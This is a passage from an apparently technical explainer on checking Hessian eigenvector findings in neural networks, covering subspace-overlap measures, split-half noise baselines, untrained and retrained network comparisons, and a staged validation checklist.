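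For the second step, *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measures the overlap between two subspaces as the average squared cosine of their principal angles. Two planes with principal angles of 0° and 60° have an overlap of $(1+0.25)/2=0.625$. For two random nine-dimensional subspaces among 23.6 million weights, the expected overlap is about 0.0000004. Trying several subspace sizes is useful because a cutoff between two similar eigenvalues can make a stable group of directions look unstable.

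The two halves can also supply the noise-only baseline. If their Hessians are $\hat H_1$ and $\hat H_2$, the true Hessian cancels out of

$$\tfrac12(\hat H_1-\hat H_2),$$

while the noise that remains has the same variance as the noise in the average of the two. If a direction has a true curvature of 5 and the halves give 5.5 and 4.9, the average is 5.2 and half the difference is 0.3. An eigenvalue of the average that is no larger than the top eigenvalue of this difference matrix could be noise. The method doesn't assume a semicircle or any other particular shape for the noise spectrum, and Lanczos can find the top eigenvalue from Hessian-vector products on the two halves.

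An untrained network is a useful second baseline because it shows which structure comes from the architecture. Wu and colleagues prove that a large two-layer network with $c$ classes, random weights and random data already has about $c-1$ outliers in the Hessian with respect to its first layer's outputs. Nine outliers in a ten-class network therefore do not by themselves show that the network has learned anything about the classes.

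Comparisons between retrained networks also need a baseline, because a high overlap between their curvature directions can arise without any similarity in what the networks learned. Wu and colleagues trained sets of five networks from different random starts and found that the top subspaces of their layer-wise Hessians overlapped strongly, even though the weights had little in common. They attribute much of this overlap to the average input to each layer. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so the averages in two networks point in broadly similar directions. For example, two long, unrelated lists of absolute values from a normal distribution have an overlap of about 0.41.

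A low overlap can also be misleading, because two networks may have the same neurons in a different order. Researchers can align the neurons first or compare the effects of an intervention instead. Bernstein and colleagues compared the effects of an intervention on 16 small transformers trained on regression tasks. On average, keeping only the steep directions in one feed-forward layer improved predictions on new tasks and worsened them on memorised ones.

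Not every claim needs all six steps. A claim about one finished model doesn't need retraining, and someone who only wants a useful edit can rely on the last step. A direction that fails the first step but passes the last may still be useful for editing, but it would be wrong to call it an eigenvector of the true Hessian. If a direction passes the first five steps and fails the last, its curvature is real but its role in the model's behaviour is unknown.
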